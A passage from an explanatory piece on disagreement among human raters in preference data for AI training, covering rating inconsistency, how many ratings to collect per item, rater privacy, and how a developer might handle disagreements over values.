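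Pan and colleagues found large differences between individuals in existing ratings. They examined pairs in which one answer scored at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Raters chose the lower-scoring answer overall in 0.6% of cases when the scores were their own, and in 28.8% when the scores were other raters' averages. Using a single other rater's scores produced a similar increase, so averaging doesn't explain it. People evidently disagree about how well an answer meets a criterion, and not only about which criteria matter. The 0.6% may also be artificially low, since Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that raters who have already picked a favourite may adjust their scores to match.

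Preserving such differences takes many more ratings. Pandita and colleagues describe three to five ratings per item as standard, but in some of their simulations, 40 to 100 per item made the best use of a fixed budget. The developer must also record who gave each rating and that person's field, which raises privacy concerns when the groups are small.

Some raters will disagree because they made a mistake, such as being impressed by a meaningless equation, and the deliberately flawed answers in the experiment would help to identify these cases. Where raters disagree about values, the developer still has to decide what the model should write. It could train the model to give both the total and the losses, or to ask whether the user wants to know about the whole city or a particular group. Giving both makes every answer longer, which raters may penalise, and asking helps only users who know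 what to ask for.
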